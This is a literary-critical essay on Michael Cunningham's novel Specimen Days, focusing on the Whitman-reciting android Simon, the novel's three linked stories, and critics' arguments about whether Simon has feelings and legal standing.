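# Michael Cunningham's "Specimen Days" and its Whitman-quoting android

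## The novel and its three stories

*Specimen Days* (2005) is a novel by the American writer Michael Cunningham, published by Farrar, Straus and Giroux on 7 June 2005. Its three long stories are set in New York, the first in the nineteenth century, the second in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the third about 150 years in the future. Cunningham was already well known for *The Hours* (1998), a novel about Virginia Woolf and two women of later generations, which won the Pulitzer Prize and the PEN/Faulkner Award. *Specimen Days* draws on the poet Walt Whitman (1819–1892) as *The Hours* drew on Woolf. Characters in all three stories quote *Leaves of Grass*, the book of poems that Whitman first published in 1855 and revised for the rest of his life, and several of them quote it without meaning to. In the last story, an artificial man named Simon quotes it because his maker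 programmed him to.

Cunningham took his title from a prose work by Whitman, which *Publishers Weekly* loosely calls the poet's 1882 autobiography in a review reprinted on Macmillan's page for the novel. Mullin, in *The Whitman of Specimen Days*, counts fifteen pages of autobiographical letter, seventy-five of diary jottings and notes from the Civil War, and about a hundred and fifty of nature notes and travel reports, with short essays on other writers mixed in. Cunningham's book also gathers separate pieces, though its subtitle is "a novel", and Jenzen (2010), in *Haunting Poetry*, reads the plural "days" as a play on that tension.

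Cunningham explained the plan in an interview with the bookseller Powell's on 21 June 2005. He had wanted to begin when industry was turning a nation of farmers into what he called a "mechanized society", then move to a future of cloning and interstellar travel. New York suited him because he lived there and had heard a historian say that the city changes almost beyond recognition every forty years or so. The first story is a ghost story, the second a thriller and the third science fiction. He said that he loved good genre fiction and had never meant to write it in a "condescending, ironic, PoMo [postmodern] way". He had briefly considered writing a whole thriller or science fiction novel, but decided that this would be presumptuous when other writers spend their lives learning how. A series of stories seemed more manageable, and he was curious to see what they would have in common.

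As a boy, Cunningham was "nuts for" the science fiction of Ray Bradbury, Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Philip K. Dick, and he suspected that some of his purple prose came from Bradbury. Of the four, only Heinlein disappointed him on rereading. More recently he had read dozens of genre books to see how they worked, including novels by Samuel Delany, Ursula K. Le Guin, Neal Stephenson and William Gibson. He had more trouble with ghost stories, and had to go back to Henry James to find one he thought relied on more than easy effects.

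### The two earlier stories

"In the Machine" opens after the wake of Simon, a young Irish immigrant crushed by a stamping machine at an ironworks a week before his wedding. His brother Lucas, who is almost thirteen, takes over his job at the same machine, because their mother hardly leaves her bed and their father, after years in a tannery, depends on a breathing machine. Lucas knows much of *Leaves of Grass* by heart, and when he is excited he speaks its lines instead of what he means to say. He begins to hear Simon's voice in the machinery and concludes that the dead live on there and want company. He fears for Simon's fiancée, Catherine, a seamstress at a factory called the Mannahatta Company. Munteán's *The Lure of Space* follows the two closely. When Lucas brings Catherine a bowl, he blurts out lines about a spinning-girl, a prostitute and a woman in labour. Catherine, who is pregnant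 and not sure that Simon was the father, thinks Lucas knows her secret. Later Lucas bumps into Whitman on Broadway, and the poet agrees that the dead are in machinery as well as in the grass. Lucas then lets the machine mangle his hand so that Catherine will have to take him to hospital and miss work. While they wait there, the Mannahatta Company burns, and Lucas runs to the fire and sees women jump from the building. Catherine is alive because of him. According to *Michael Cunningham, Specimen Days*, by Duranti, Mitrano and Tattoni, Lucas dies.

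This fire is modeled on the one at the Triangle Waist Factory, a block from Washington Square, on 25 March 1911, when workers found the exits blocked and 146 people died. Whitman had been dead for almost twenty years by then. Paul Kincaid, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, points out that Cunningham moved the disaster back in time so that it and the poet could appear in the same story. Cunningham acknowledges such liberties in an author's note, where he refers anyone who wants "the absolute truth" about the period to *Gotham*, a history of the city by Edwin Burrows and Mike Wallace.

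"The Children's Crusade" follows Cat, a Black forensic psychologist who takes calls from people threatening violence for the New York police. One caller, a boy, later walks up to a stranger, hugs him and sets off a bomb. Other children do the same, and a boy who phones Cat quotes Whitman as he talks. She consults a Whitman scholar at New York University, who explains that the poet found every life miraculous, but this doesn't help the investigation. The police eventually find an old woman who calls herself Walt Whitman. She has taken in abandoned and abused children and raised them in an apartment papered with pages of *Leaves of Grass*, and she wants to bring down a poisoned industrial world and start again with something like Whitman's. The last of her boys turns up at Cat's door with explosives strapped to him. Cat, whose son Luke died after a doctor's misdiagnosis, gives up her job and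 her rich lover, Simon, and leaves the city with the boy by train. He tells her that she is in the family now. In the closing lines, she understands that one day he will love her enough to kill her.

The same three figures, a man, a woman and a boy, thus return with their names slightly altered, and so does Whitman:

| | "In the Machine" | "The Children's Crusade" | "Like Beauty" |
|---|---|---|---|
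| The man | Simon, an ironworker, dead before the story opens | Simon, a trader in futures | Simon, an artificial human |
| The woman | Catherine, a seamstress | Cat, a police psychologist | Catareen, an alien refugee |
| The boy | Lucas, who takes his brother's job | Luke, a child bomber | Luke, a young prophet |
| Whitman | The poet in person | A woman who uses his name | A program |

The characters do not remember one another, and nothing in the plot requires them to be the same souls reborn, though LA Weekly's reviewer suggests that a reader may see them that way. Objects also pass from story to story. Lucas gives Catherine a white porcelain bowl, which Cat later buys in a shop for her Simon and which appears again in the future. Duranti and colleagues call it a constant love token. A music box also survives into the third story. Horses recur too. A riderless one gallops down Broadway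 in Cat's New York, and the novel ends with a rider. The point of view changes most. Jenzen observes that Lucas is at the centre of the first story, Cat of the second and Simon of the third. The reader therefore knows the first Simon as a corpse and a voice, sees the second through his lover's eyes, and first shares a Simon's thoughts in the third story, where he is an android.

### "Like Beauty"

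By the third story, New York has become a theme park of its own past. According to a review in The A.V. Club, nuclear meltdowns ruined the region. Bookreporter's review attributes the ruin to the child bombers of the second story, a link that Jenzen treats only as possible. Much of the country's interior is still recovering from fallout, and drones watch what is left. The city is full of refugees from Nadia, the first inhabited planet that people from Earth have reached. The Nadians, a lizard-like people, lived in mud huts on their own planet and had no writing. They came to Earth hoping for something better and found work as servants, nannies and street sweepers.

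Simon is a simulo, the novel's word for an artificial human (critics also write android, cyborg or clone). A company called Dangerous Encounters employs him to frighten tourists by playing a mugger in Central Park, part of the theme park known as Old New York. Customers pay for an assault that follows an agreed script. He looks and talks like a man, except that a poetry chip in his programming makes him recite Whitman involuntarily. His friend Marcus is also a simulo. The authorities have turned against their kind, and Simon watches drones kill Marcus. He expects to be next because he is known to be Marcus's friend. His programming also directs him to Denver on June 21, without explaining what will happen there, and he decides to go.

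Simon asks Catareen to come with him because he has put her in danger merely by talking to her. She is a Nadian, about four and a half feet tall with emerald skin, who works as a nanny to two human children named Tomcruise and Katemoss. They escape the drones in a chase that Duranti and colleagues compare to a film scene, with Bruce Springsteen's "Born to Run" on the soundtrack, and head west across a country that has broken up into territories and cults. On the way they fall in with an outlaw Christian sect and with Luke, a boy with birth defects who has a messianic hold over its members. Luke joins them, and the three drive on in a Winnebago that runs on radiation. When they sit down to eat together, Simon remembers an old video of a family at a meal.

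The fugitives are heading for Denver, where Simon finds Emory Lowell, the man who made him. *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* gives their destination as California in its plot summary but later names Denver, as do the reviews and Duranti and colleagues. Lowell explains that he put poetry into his simulos to give them some moral sense. He and a group of humans, Nadians, androids and children of mixed descent have built a spaceship and are about to leave Earth. The passengers, whom the novel calls pilgrims, intend to settle on a planet they know only from visions of mountains, fruit trees, a small fishing village and warm rain. They have named it Paumanok, after the old native name for Long Island, where Whitman was born. One of the travellers is a baby with celery-coloured skin, Nadian eyes and a nose like Lowell's. Luke decides to go with them, and wants Simon to come because Simon has begun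 to feel familiar to him.

Catareen, however, is dying. Simon gives up his place on the ship to stay with her until she dies, then tries to board and finds it gone. Some accounts of the story include only his decision to stay, and others only his attempt to board. *Of homes and the 'unhomely'*, which cites the novel page by page, gives the sequence most fully, with Simon rushing out immediately after her death to discover that the ship has just taken off. Duranti and colleagues also describe both events, writing in one passage that he renounces the voyage to be at her deathbed and in another that he has "just missed" the rocket. To them, Catareen almost seems to have hastened her own death so that he could catch it.

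Simon gives up a safe place on the ship to stay with Catareen while she is alive, and wants it back once she is dead. The order matters because a reader who hears only that he gave up his place may suppose he prefers Earth to Paumanok. He plainly does not, since he runs for the ship. But he is late because he stayed with her, so missing the launch is not simply bad luck either.

After the ship leaves, he takes a horse. A change he cannot name passes through his circuits, and he rides through long grass towards the mountains, reciting Whitman. The words near the very end come from "Song of the Open Road", in which the poet declares the earth sufficient and the constellations "very well where they are". The lines suit a character who has just failed to leave Earth. Duranti and colleagues see the scene as the closing shot of a Western, with the lone hero riding into the sunset, and wonder in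 a parenthesis whether Cunningham means it ironically.

His remarks to Powell's make that less likely, though an author's stated intentions do not settle how a scene reads. Besides denying any irony about the genres, he said he thought of all his books as ending happily, though he admitted that many readers disagreed. He meant only that life goes on and that the books end "with somebody moving into some uncertain future," which may prove terrible, great or a mixture. Cat, on her train with a boy who will probably kill her, fits that description, and so does Simon on his horse. "In the Machine" fits it only if one looks past Lucas to Catherine, who was not at her sewing machine when the fire started.

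## Why the android recites Whitman

Simon does not know why he recites Whitman until he reaches Denver and asks Emory Lowell, who designed him. Jacqueline Rose, reviewing the novel for the London Review of Books (2005), explains that people built simulos like Simon to travel into endless space, a journey too cruel to force on human beings who feel time passing. The first experimental simulos turned out either suicidal or ecstatic and murderous, so Lowell had more than one worry when he designed Simon. "We were hubristic," Lowell admits to him, and says he and his colleagues underestimated the complexity of the genome.

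Critics tend to conflate three features of Simon that affect how he treats other people. One is a programmed manner. He tells Catareen that he is "programmed to be something that resembles kind" (p. 221), which describes his behaviour but leaves open whether he is actually kind. Another is an inhibition. According to Rose, Simon starts to shut down at the prospect of harming someone. This inhibition requires him to recognise that harm is coming, but it need not give him any reason to object to it. He can evidently still play a mugger, since he doesn't injure his customers.

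The poetry chip is separate, and Lowell explains it on page 281. He tells Simon that he could have programmed him to be helpful and kind, but "wanted to give you some moral sense as well". He thought that a simulo who carried the work of great poets would be "better able to appreciate the consequences of your actions". So Lowell does not think kindness is enough. A kind person can still do damage by failing to see what an act will mean for somebody else, and the poems were supposed to help Simon see it.

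He does not explain how verse stored on a chip would turn into judgement. Whitman is a reasonable choice if the idea was to teach by sympathy, because he writes as though he had become the people he describes. Rose quotes his line about being the hounded slave and wincing at the bite of the dogs. A machine that absorbed such a line might learn something about being hunted, but Simon's chip does not seem to work that way. Jenzen describes it as a "moral code" with a glitch that produces lines at random. Gürel (2014), in *Re-Writing the Eugenic Whitman in Michael Cunningham's Specimen Days (2005)*, adds that the chip's apparently random firing puts Simon's life in danger, presumably because a man who breaks into verse is easy to identify as a simulo. *The World Has Gone Wrong*, a review in Vector, describes a less random pattern in which Simon recites in times of stress. If that is right, the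 lines at least arrive when he has something to decide, though he still cannot summon or suppress them.

### Speaking without meaning to

In this novel, involuntary quotation is speaking another person's words without deciding to. It differs from reading or remembering the words, and above all from meaning them, which is using them to say something the speaker wants to say and would stand by if asked.

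In the first story, Lucas remembers Whitman's lines from reading them. Duranti and colleagues point to the passage he reads in bed each evening and to his boast that he needs no school because he has "Walt's book". But he can't control when he recites. "He hadn't meant to speak as the book," the narrator remarks, and "he never did." Gürel notes that the recitations happen when he is agitated, and wonders whether to call them a symptom of mental disease or a kind of prophecy. Some fit the moment with what LA Weekly's reviewer calls "stunning appropriateness", and others jar. The fit can come entirely from the listener, as when Catherine connects his lines with her own secret.

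Simon has never had the book the way Lucas has. Lowell put the lines in him, and Simon hates reciting them. "I'm sick," he complains, "of spitting out lines of verse I don't even understand." Later, describing his inner life to Catareen, he mentions "these involuntary fits of poetry" (p. 266) and explains that Lowell designed his whole manner of talking, down to the slang. In ordinary speech, the impulse to say something is still his own even though the wording is Lowell's, but he recites the poetry without any such impulse.

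A *New York Magazine* review that Jenzen quotes describes the characters who cite Whitman as "displaying not an affinity but a symptom". That is fair to Simon but less fair to Lucas, who can't help reciting the book but also loves it. Lucas could at least go back to the page and think about what he had said. Simon gets a line he doesn't understand, at a moment he hasn't chosen, and is annoyed by it, so it is hard to see how Lowell's plan would teach him about consequences.

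### The same poems and the child bombers

"The Children's Crusade" comes close to testing Lowell's theory about 150 years before he does. The old woman's boys grew up with *Leaves of Grass* on every wall, and *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* notes that she never let them outside until they were ready to kill. Their readiness to kill suggests that exposure to the poems isn't enough to produce a moral sense.

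They do express a view about the consequences of their actions, in Whitman's terms. "We don't die," a boy tells Cat on the phone. "We go into the grass. We go into the trees." He adds that the smallest sprout shows there is really no death. Another of the group's lines, that to die is different from what anyone supposed "and luckier", appears in capitals on a wall as a threat. Someone who believes this literally has little reason to think that a bomb harms its victims. The child in Duranti and colleagues' account goes further and says that it isn't murder if you do it with love. Lowell hoped that poetry would make consequences vivid, but here it has led the group to discount death, the worst of them.

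Simon's trouble is that he recites words he doesn't understand, while the boys' is that they have understood the words after a fashion and acted on them. Landon (2011), in *Slipstream Then, Slipstream Now*, writes that they take Whitman "so horribly literally", and calls Whitman's book their "savagely interpreted programming".

It is also hard to get rules from Whitman. The scholar whom Cat consults will not call him a patriot, because the word implies "a certain fixed notion of right versus wrong", and Whitman wrote that he made the poem of evil too and was himself as much evil as good. If every life is miraculous, as the scholar tells Cat, a reader could conclude that nobody may be killed or, like the old woman's boys, that killing does not matter much because nobody is ever lost. The old woman chose between these readings for reasons that come from outside the poems. She wants to get back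 to Whitman's time because she thinks he was the last great man who truly loved the world, and the machinery was only starting up in his day. She doesn't claim to have found this view of history in his verse. "I don't think you get a message from poetry, really," she tells Cat. "You get a sense of beauty."

The bombers are a poor test of Whitman's influence, because they were abandoned and abused before she found them, she trained them to kill, and they had no inhibition to stop them. Simon's history is different on every count. So the story does not show that Whitman made them murderers, and Lowell claimed only that poetry would make a simulo "better able" to weigh what he did. But a person can be immersed in these poems and still kill strangers, so the poems cannot guarantee Simon's good behaviour. Rose notices that Lowell's first simulos, ecstatic and murderous, resemble the boy whom Cat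 rescues. Lowell responded to that failure by adding Whitman, the same poet the boy had on his walls.

The inhibition explains why Simon hurts nobody much more simply than the poems do. He shuts down before he can do harm, so he would be just as harmless with any other text on his chip. The poems can only be credited for acts the inhibition does not cover, where he goes out of his way for someone. He does this at least twice, when he takes Catareen with him as he flees New York and when he stays with her while she is dying. His programmed kindness might explain the first. It seems less likely to explain the second, because he loses his place on the ship by staying, and the programming was designed to imitate kindness.

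Gürel argues that staying helps neither Simon nor Catareen, and values the decision for that reason, as something beyond calculation. This understates the good it does, since company is worth something to a dying person. Even on Gürel's view, the decision is an odd success for Lowell, who wanted his simulo to think harder about consequences and got one who disregards them when he cares about somebody. Nothing in the episode ties the decision to a line of verse. The poems may have influenced it, and so may several weeks on the road with Catareen.

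### Whose voice is it?

Critics disagree about what it means for Whitman to speak through other people. Rose contrasts the book with *The Hours*, where a character reads Virginia Woolf. In *Specimen Days*, she argues, nobody really reads Whitman. The characters speak his words, and he takes over their voices. This sharpens a question she finds in all of Cunningham's fiction, whether entering somebody else's mind or body is "generosity or terrifying invasion". Whitman's work supports both answers. He winces with the slave, but he also tells the reader, in lines the novel leaves out, that he has embraced them and will "henceforth possess you to myself".

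Lowell meant the chip as a gift, but Simon, who had no say in it and has to live with it, experiences it as an intrusion. *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* widens Rose's question to what happens when a figure from the past enters the collective mind of a later culture. That suits the novel as a whole, but it overlooks Simon's complaint about the words that come out of his own mouth.

Landon places Simon in a much older tradition of talking heads, the artificial heads of legend that speak, usually in riddles. The best known belonged to Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century friar and natural philosopher. In the popular version, Bacon makes a brass head and falls asleep waiting for it to speak. It says "Time is", "Time was" and "Time is past" to a servant who sees no point in waking Bacon, and then it shatters.

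William Douglas O'Connor, later a close friend of Whitman's, reworked the legend in "The Brazen Android". He wrote the story in the early 1860s, and it appeared in 1891, after his death. O'Connor's Bacon wants to frighten King Henry III into taking good advice by pushing the head into his bedroom at night while a man hidden behind it speaks. Bacon's sinister former teacher, Malatesti, would rather have a spirit inhabit the head. The head ends up in pieces, and Bacon decides this is just as well, because his plan would have saved the country from tyranny only by strengthening its superstition.

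Whitman himself is part of the link with Cunningham. The Whitman scholar Ed Folsom, whom Landon quotes, thinks O'Connor split the poet's voice, giving the hopeful part to Bacon and the darker part to Malatesti. Cunningham makes no such division, but Folsom finds a similar effect in the novel, where Whitman's words "suddenly take on a dark meaning when stripped from their context". Landon finds other parallels. Lowell is part Whitman and part Bacon, and Bacon's servant has an unusually large head, like Lucas. Even the drones that hunt Simon count as talking heads, though they speak badly, and one drone's question about whether there is a problem comes out as "Arsh da o prada ho".

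Some of this comparison is more ingenious than convincing, since large heads are common in fiction. It is most useful for showing how Simon differs from O'Connor's brass head, which has no opinion about the man behind it. Simon resents having to speak lines that one man wrote and another installed, and he can describe the arrangement. Landon sees this difference too. He classes both works as slipstream, meaning fiction that uses the devices of science fiction for purposes outside the genre and leaves the reader with a sense of strangeness, and he adds that the characters should feel the strangeness as well. Simon feels it every time he hears himself. Landon also recalls Whitman's promise that "many long dumb voices" would speak through him. Simon's situation is the reverse, because he has plenty to say for himself but must keep stopping to speak for Whitman.

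Duranti and colleagues are more hopeful about the chip. They call Whitman's text a "seed", or a catalyst, which gives the characters a structure around which their awareness can grow. They accept that the characters recite by rote, often without understanding, but think understanding can come later. In their account, the chip "gradually works its magic" and turns Simon from a dispenser of fear into someone with finer feelings. This reading comes closest to Lowell's own hopes, but it doesn't show that the chip caused the change. Over the same period, Simon sees Marcus die, runs for his life and grows attached to Catareen, and any of these might have changed him without the poems. The boys in the papered apartment also had Whitman's text, and Duranti and colleagues call what happened to them indoctrination, so something besides the poems must determine their effect.

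In a 2009 article on the novel, cited in *Of homes and the 'unhomely'*, Aris Mousoutzanis writes that the quotations do not underscore a situation or lift it to another level, but "sound mostly nonsensical, ironic, or even comical". Salon (2005) similarly complained that Whitman was "extraneous" in practice. *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* rejects Mousoutzanis's view as reductive. It treats the fragments as mourning for a culture that Americans have lost and half want back, and argues that nobody in the novel understands Whitman because he has become foreign to the country that produced him.

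The two positions are closer than the reply makes them sound, because Mousoutzanis is describing how the lines sound in a scene, while the reply is about why they might be there. If a culture had forgotten its poet, his words would probably sound like nonsense when someone blurted them out. Jenzen usefully corrects both positions by describing lines that break in seemingly at random but occasionally fit. Mousoutzanis's point still undermines Lowell's purposes, because a line may mean nothing to the simulo who has just spoken it, even if a critic can learn a great deal from it about American memory.

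### The last quotation

Simon's final quotation, on page 305, follows Catareen's death and the launch. It is the passage from "Song of the Open Road" about the earth and the constellations, ending, "I know they suffice for those who belong to them." Landon believes that Simon voices these words "with new understanding", and that the whole novel moves towards this point, as Simon comes to embody Whitman's ideals more fully than Lowell, the man who programmed him. Lowell risks everything on a rocket and a planet that may be uninhabitable, while Simon rides west on a horse to see what is there, which Landon takes as a preference for gradual improvement over a single leap. Gürel also sees a change in Simon, and borrows a phrase from "Song of Myself" to say that the chip "successfully invites his soul". *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* finds the quoted line less settled, with an anxiety about who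 belongs on earth and who does not.

The line fits the occasion. In Whitman's poem, those who belong to the constellations are a figure of speech, but in the novel they are real people, and Luke has just left with some of them. The fit proves little about Simon, though, because Lucas's outbursts were sometimes apt too, even when he had not meant to speak. Also, Cunningham, not the chip, chose the line. LA Weekly's reviewer pictured him poring over a list of the best Whitman lines pinned above his desk, and a novelist would naturally save a good one for the last page.

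Simon's desires are better evidence, though they support two readings. Two pages earlier he stood under the departing ship and shouted for it to wait. Now he says he does not want the constellations any nearer. Either he has changed his mind and means what he says, or the chip has fired under stress, as Vector says it does, and produced a sentiment he does not share. The nameless change in his circuits slightly favours a change of mind, but the narrator does not connect it with the poem.

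Knowing whether Simon chose to speak would help us judge whether he means the line. Duranti and colleagues assume he did choose, since they have him quoting Whitman "to cheer himself on". If they are right, he is using a line for his own purpose for the first time, which is very close to meaning it. This reading seems more natural, but it rests on the change in Simon and not on the recital, which would sound the same if the chip had produced it without his choosing. Someone could ordinarily find out by asking him to put the line in his own words, but nobody is there to ask, since Catareen is dead and the ship has gone, and the novel ends one paragraph later.

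## Whether Simon feels, and whether he counts as a person

Simon believes he lacks something that other creatures have. As he and Catareen set out, he can only tell her, "I want something. I feel a lack" (p. 232). In Denver, on the page where Lowell explains the poetry, he describes "this sense of a missing part" and tries to name it, first as "engagement", then as "aliveness", and adds that "Catareen calls it stroth" (p. 281).

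Someone with stroth would presumably be involved in his own life, and what happened to him would matter to him. The word "aliveness" appears earlier in the novel, in a passage from "In the Machine" that Duranti and colleagues quote. Lucas longs for the noise of the city, where people dance, weep, beg and barter with a vigour that he privately calls soul and thinks of as "a defiant, uncrushable aliveness". Simon therefore says he lacks something very close to what Lucas means by a soul in that passage.

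Stroth is also an alien's word. Simon measures himself against something a Nadian can recognise and name, rather than against humans, so being human can't be a condition of having it.

Simon's complaint that he lacks feelings is odd, because a creature with no feelings at all would not miss them. If he is describing himself correctly, he already feels a little and wants to feel more. People numbed by grief sometimes say much the same, and no one concludes that they are machines. But Simon might also say this without feeling anything, a possibility he raises himself.

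### Simon's case against himself

He puts it to Catareen in a speech on page 266, which Landon quotes at length. It amounts to an argument:

1. Lowell designed Simon's voice and personality, down to the cadences and vocabulary, to make him seem more human.
2. What Simon says aloud does not match what he hears inside his head.
3. Behind both there is only circuitry "going through the motions".
4. He is therefore "mechanical" and "heartless", and Catareen would recoil if she could see inside his head.

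The claim about his voice is true, but it proves little, because other characters in the novel have manufactured voices too. In her Salon review, Laura Miller notes that Cat adopts a "queenly bearing" and "schoolmarm diction" to get along in the world, and talks like a policewoman because her boyfriend enjoys it. *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* cites Fred, an underemployed actor who "was becoming what he'd once pretended to be: a wisecracking waiter" (p. 108). Unlike Simon, Cat and Fred had some choice about their parts. But Lowell's design doesn't show that Simon feels nothing, only that his pleasant manner is poor evidence of feeling, since he would have it either way.

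The mismatch between Simon's words and what he hears inside counts against his conclusion, because there can only be a mismatch if he hears something inside. He also decides for himself what to say, even if the wording is Lowell's. A being that makes decisions and finds its own voice strange already has a good deal of inner life.

During the same conversation he recognises a similar divide in Catareen, "between who you appeared to be and who you knew yourself to be". Miller takes this to suggest that the disconnection may be common to all sentient creatures rather than a sign that Simon is artificial. The suggestion rests on only two characters, an android and an alien, though Cat, a human, would be a third. Niall Harrison, in a review that Vector republished from *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, complains that Catareen is too comprehensible as a human to be a believable alien. If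 he is right, her experience is weaker evidence that the divide extends beyond human beings.

Catareen's divide between outside and inside also differs from Simon's, because she keeps things back. The reader learns late that on Nadia she was one of a group of rebels who faced death for withholding part of their harvest from the kings. Just before she dies, Simon realises that she has always had a "privacy so deep it was almost inaudible", a phrase Rose quotes. She could have told him more if she had wanted to, whereas Simon can't make his voice fit his thoughts even when he tries. Miller is still right that a creature can be one thing outside and another inside without being a machine.

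Simon's remaining evidence is his circuitry. "Going through the motions" already means acting without feeling, which is what he has to prove. His prediction that Catareen would recoil doesn't help him either, since most people would recoil from a working human brain and would not find any kindness by looking at it. Simon also isn't wholly mechanical, since Miller calls him "semibiological" and Lowell talks about his genome. His circuits would show that he is heartless only if circuits cannot feel, and he gives no reason to believe that.

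Landon treats the speech as evidence on the other side. He sees Simon's introspection as one sign that Simon is working towards a "visceral understanding" of the poems, and there has to be somebody inside to do the understanding. But Lowell could have programmed the introspection too, since he wanted his simulo to seem human and self-doubt is a very human thing to express. Simon says the expression is beyond his control, so "mechanical" and "heartless" may be Lowell's choice of words, and Catareen cannot tell how much of the confession is Simon's own.

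Still, Simon's voice was designed to make him seem human, and he uses it to tell someone that he is a machine. This works against the purpose of the design, which makes it a little more likely that the impulse to say it is his own.

Readers have more evidence of Simon's feelings than Catareen does, because the narration follows his thoughts. Beside a stretch of water with her and Luke, he has "a new sensation" that seems to come from the "pure strangeness" of being there in such company (p. 262). Watching Lowell's pilgrims prepare to leave, he thinks that they are crazy, and then that the passengers on the Mayflower probably were too (p. 293). When a novelist states that a character has a sensation, readers accept it unless they have reason to distrust the narration. The characters have no access to the narration, so Catareen has to rely on Simon's words and behaviour, and a judge would have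 less evidence than she does.

In the first story, Lucas wonders whether the machines at the ironworks love, think and admire people. The narrator is reporting the beliefs of a bereaved, half-starved boy, and never describes what it is like to be a stamping machine. Unless the reader accepts the ghosts as real, Lucas is attributing minds to machines that have none. Simon makes the opposite mistake when he argues himself out of believing that he has a mind.

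### What he does

Rose mentions that Simon dreams and has a memory. The dreaming is useful evidence because she describes it as part of a complexity that the makers of the simulos did not predict. A tearful speech might be a feature Lowell added to win people over, but he had no such motive for giving his simulos dreams. However, other people learn about a dream only when the dreamer tells them. Memory is weaker evidence on its own, since a machine can store a record without caring about it. But Simon's memories sometimes come to him as a person's would, as when sitting down to a meal with Catareen and Luke reminds him of the family in an old video.

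Simon came to Denver for an explanation of himself, but he stays to look after Catareen when Luke chooses the ship. Readers can judge this conduct without relying on the narrator's account of his feelings. *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* notes that it is the android who accepts responsibility for the dying alien, and reads this as an indictment of the human race. In a passage quoted in *Furthering My Education (2015)*, a student's essay on Cunningham and Philip K. Dick, Mousoutzanis observes that Simon finds fulfilment in his relationship with Catareen and not in meeting his maker.

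In its everyday sense, "heartless" means not caring what happens to other people, and by that standard Simon is wrong about himself. He might behave this way and feel nothing, but the same is true of anyone, and people ordinarily judge one another's feelings by this kind of evidence, giving most weight to acts that require some sacrifice.

The narrator says outright that Simon feels a nameless "pure change" after the ship has gone, and places the feeling in the circuitry that he had cited as proof of his heartlessness. Simon already has the word "stroth" and doesn't use it, so the change may be something else, or he may have finally found stroth without recognising it. Duranti and colleagues call this his "definitive conversion from cyborg to human hero". "Conversion" seems too strong, because he has the same circuits as before and has felt something without becoming human.

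Harrison argues that once Simon's artificial nature becomes clear, Simon is "no more than a tin man" and the future is Oz. He calls "I feel a lack" an "unrevealing revelation" that only sets up a predictable escape, first from the city and then perhaps from Earth. Kameron Hurley, in *Speciman Dayz*, jokingly makes a similar complaint, listing "Robots… are people too!!!" among the things perhaps meant to be surprising.

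The comparison with Oz is a good one. In L. Frank Baum's story, the Tin Woodman is sure he has no heart, yet he weeps when he steps on a beetle. The reader can see that he already has what he is asking for, and the same is true of Simon well before Denver. Whether the android in "Like Beauty" has feelings is therefore an easy question to answer. But nobody in Oz proposes to destroy the Tin Woodman for lacking a heart, while Simon's feelings do nothing to protect him from the authorities. Harrison's objection does not address that part of the story.

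### The law on simulos

Having feelings means having experiences that are good or bad for whoever has them, such as fear or attachment. Legal standing is the capacity to hold rights that a court will enforce. It's possible to have either without the other, since a company can own property and sue although it feels nothing, and a dog can suffer but cannot bring a case. A soul is harder to define. Lucas uses the word to mean vigour, while a Christian would more likely mean something given by God that outlives the body.

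In the novel, the legal dispute is about souls. "Somebody in Texas invented and patented a soul-measuring apparatus," but the courts disallowed it. According to Rose, the authorities declared simulos illegal once it proved impossible to know whether they had souls. A simulo must either surrender and waste away in prison or be destroyed. Christians have just won an election, which is "not good news for simulos". Shortly before the drones kill him, Marcus asks Simon why they shouldn't be nervous all the time.

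The courts had good reason to reject the machine. A device can't measure souls until people agree what a soul is, and a false reading could have condemned every simulo in the country. But the failure to find a test didn't justify the ban. If nobody knows whether simulos have souls, destroying them may kill beings that do. Leaving them alone would have risked much less, since at worst people would have given simulos consideration they didn't deserve.

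Even certainty that simulos had no souls would not explain the ban, since the Winnebago that carries Simon to Denver presumably has no soul either and is legal. Rose suggests a more practical motive. People built simulos for journeys into endless space, and the authorities are exterminating them because their unexpected complexity, including their ability to dream, interferes with that function. Yet dreaming is also some of the best evidence that a simulo has an inner life.

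Harrison describes Simon as "stolen property". If that is his legal status, stealing or damaging him wrongs his owner. Yet the authorities also order simulos to surrender. They expect simulos to understand and obey the law, and lock them in cells like human offenders, so a simulo has a person's duties without any of the rights. American slave law contained the same inconsistency, treating enslaved people as property to be bought and sold but as persons when punishing them for crimes. Landon, too, finds the plight of both simulos and Nadians "horribly similar" to the slavery that William Douglas O'Connor campaigned against.

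Jenzen goes further and describes the simulos as "enslaved inhabitants of colonised planets". This is a mistake, since humans made the simulos on Earth, and the other inhabited planet in the story belongs to the Nadians. The mistake is understandable because, as Rose writes, both simulos and Nadians may be killed simply for interfering with the "accuracy" of the world.

The difference between them matters, though, because nobody in the story doubts that Nadians can think and suffer. They reached Earth on vessels called Promise Ships and became cheap labour. When Simon asks Catareen whether she misses her planet, she says no: "Nothing there" (pp. 264–5). *Of homes and the 'unhomely'* calls the Nadians effectively a slave race. Mousoutzanis notes that the technologically advanced colonisers in science fiction are usually aliens, but in this story they are humans, whose exploration of space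 has turned into exploitation.

So a better test might not be enough to save the simulos. If the courts had accepted the Texan's machine and it had shown that Simon had a soul, he might have escaped the drones, but the Nadians' experience suggests that he would then have gone to work sweeping streets. People on Earth can agree that a creature has feelings and still treat it as a servant, because they give up nothing by agreeing unless they also grant it rights.

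Simon shares some of this attitude, since he worries about falling short of human beings but takes it for granted that Catareen does. Harrison finds his affection for her "well-meaning but patronising", and thinks the reader can see this because earlier stories have already introduced the intelligence behind her eyes. Harrison also notes that the two, an alien refugee and a piece of stolen property, ought to be closer in station than the couples in those stories but still don't treat each other as equals. Just before Simon explains to Catareen how heartless he is, the narration dwells on her people's failure to invent writing in ten thousand years (p. 265).

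### Two other novels about made people

Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, also published in 2005, is narrated by Kathy, one of a group of clones bred to donate their organs. Rose compares the two books on the question of whether clones have souls. Kathy's voice is flat and somewhat detached, and readers may respond with boredom or slight mistrust. Rose argues that readers see only at the end that withholding their sympathy has made them part of the struggle, since the world around Kathy had also been slow to admit that clones had inner lives. Kathy's ability to remember and tell her story is the proof of her inner life, as it was in the early slave narratives.

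Cunningham gives the reader Simon's thoughts from the start, so he doesn't lay this trap. Simon himself is the most reluctant to believe that he has feelings. Rose says that the simulos "know exactly who and what they are", which is right about their origins and their danger. But on page 266 Simon is much less sure what follows from being made of circuits.

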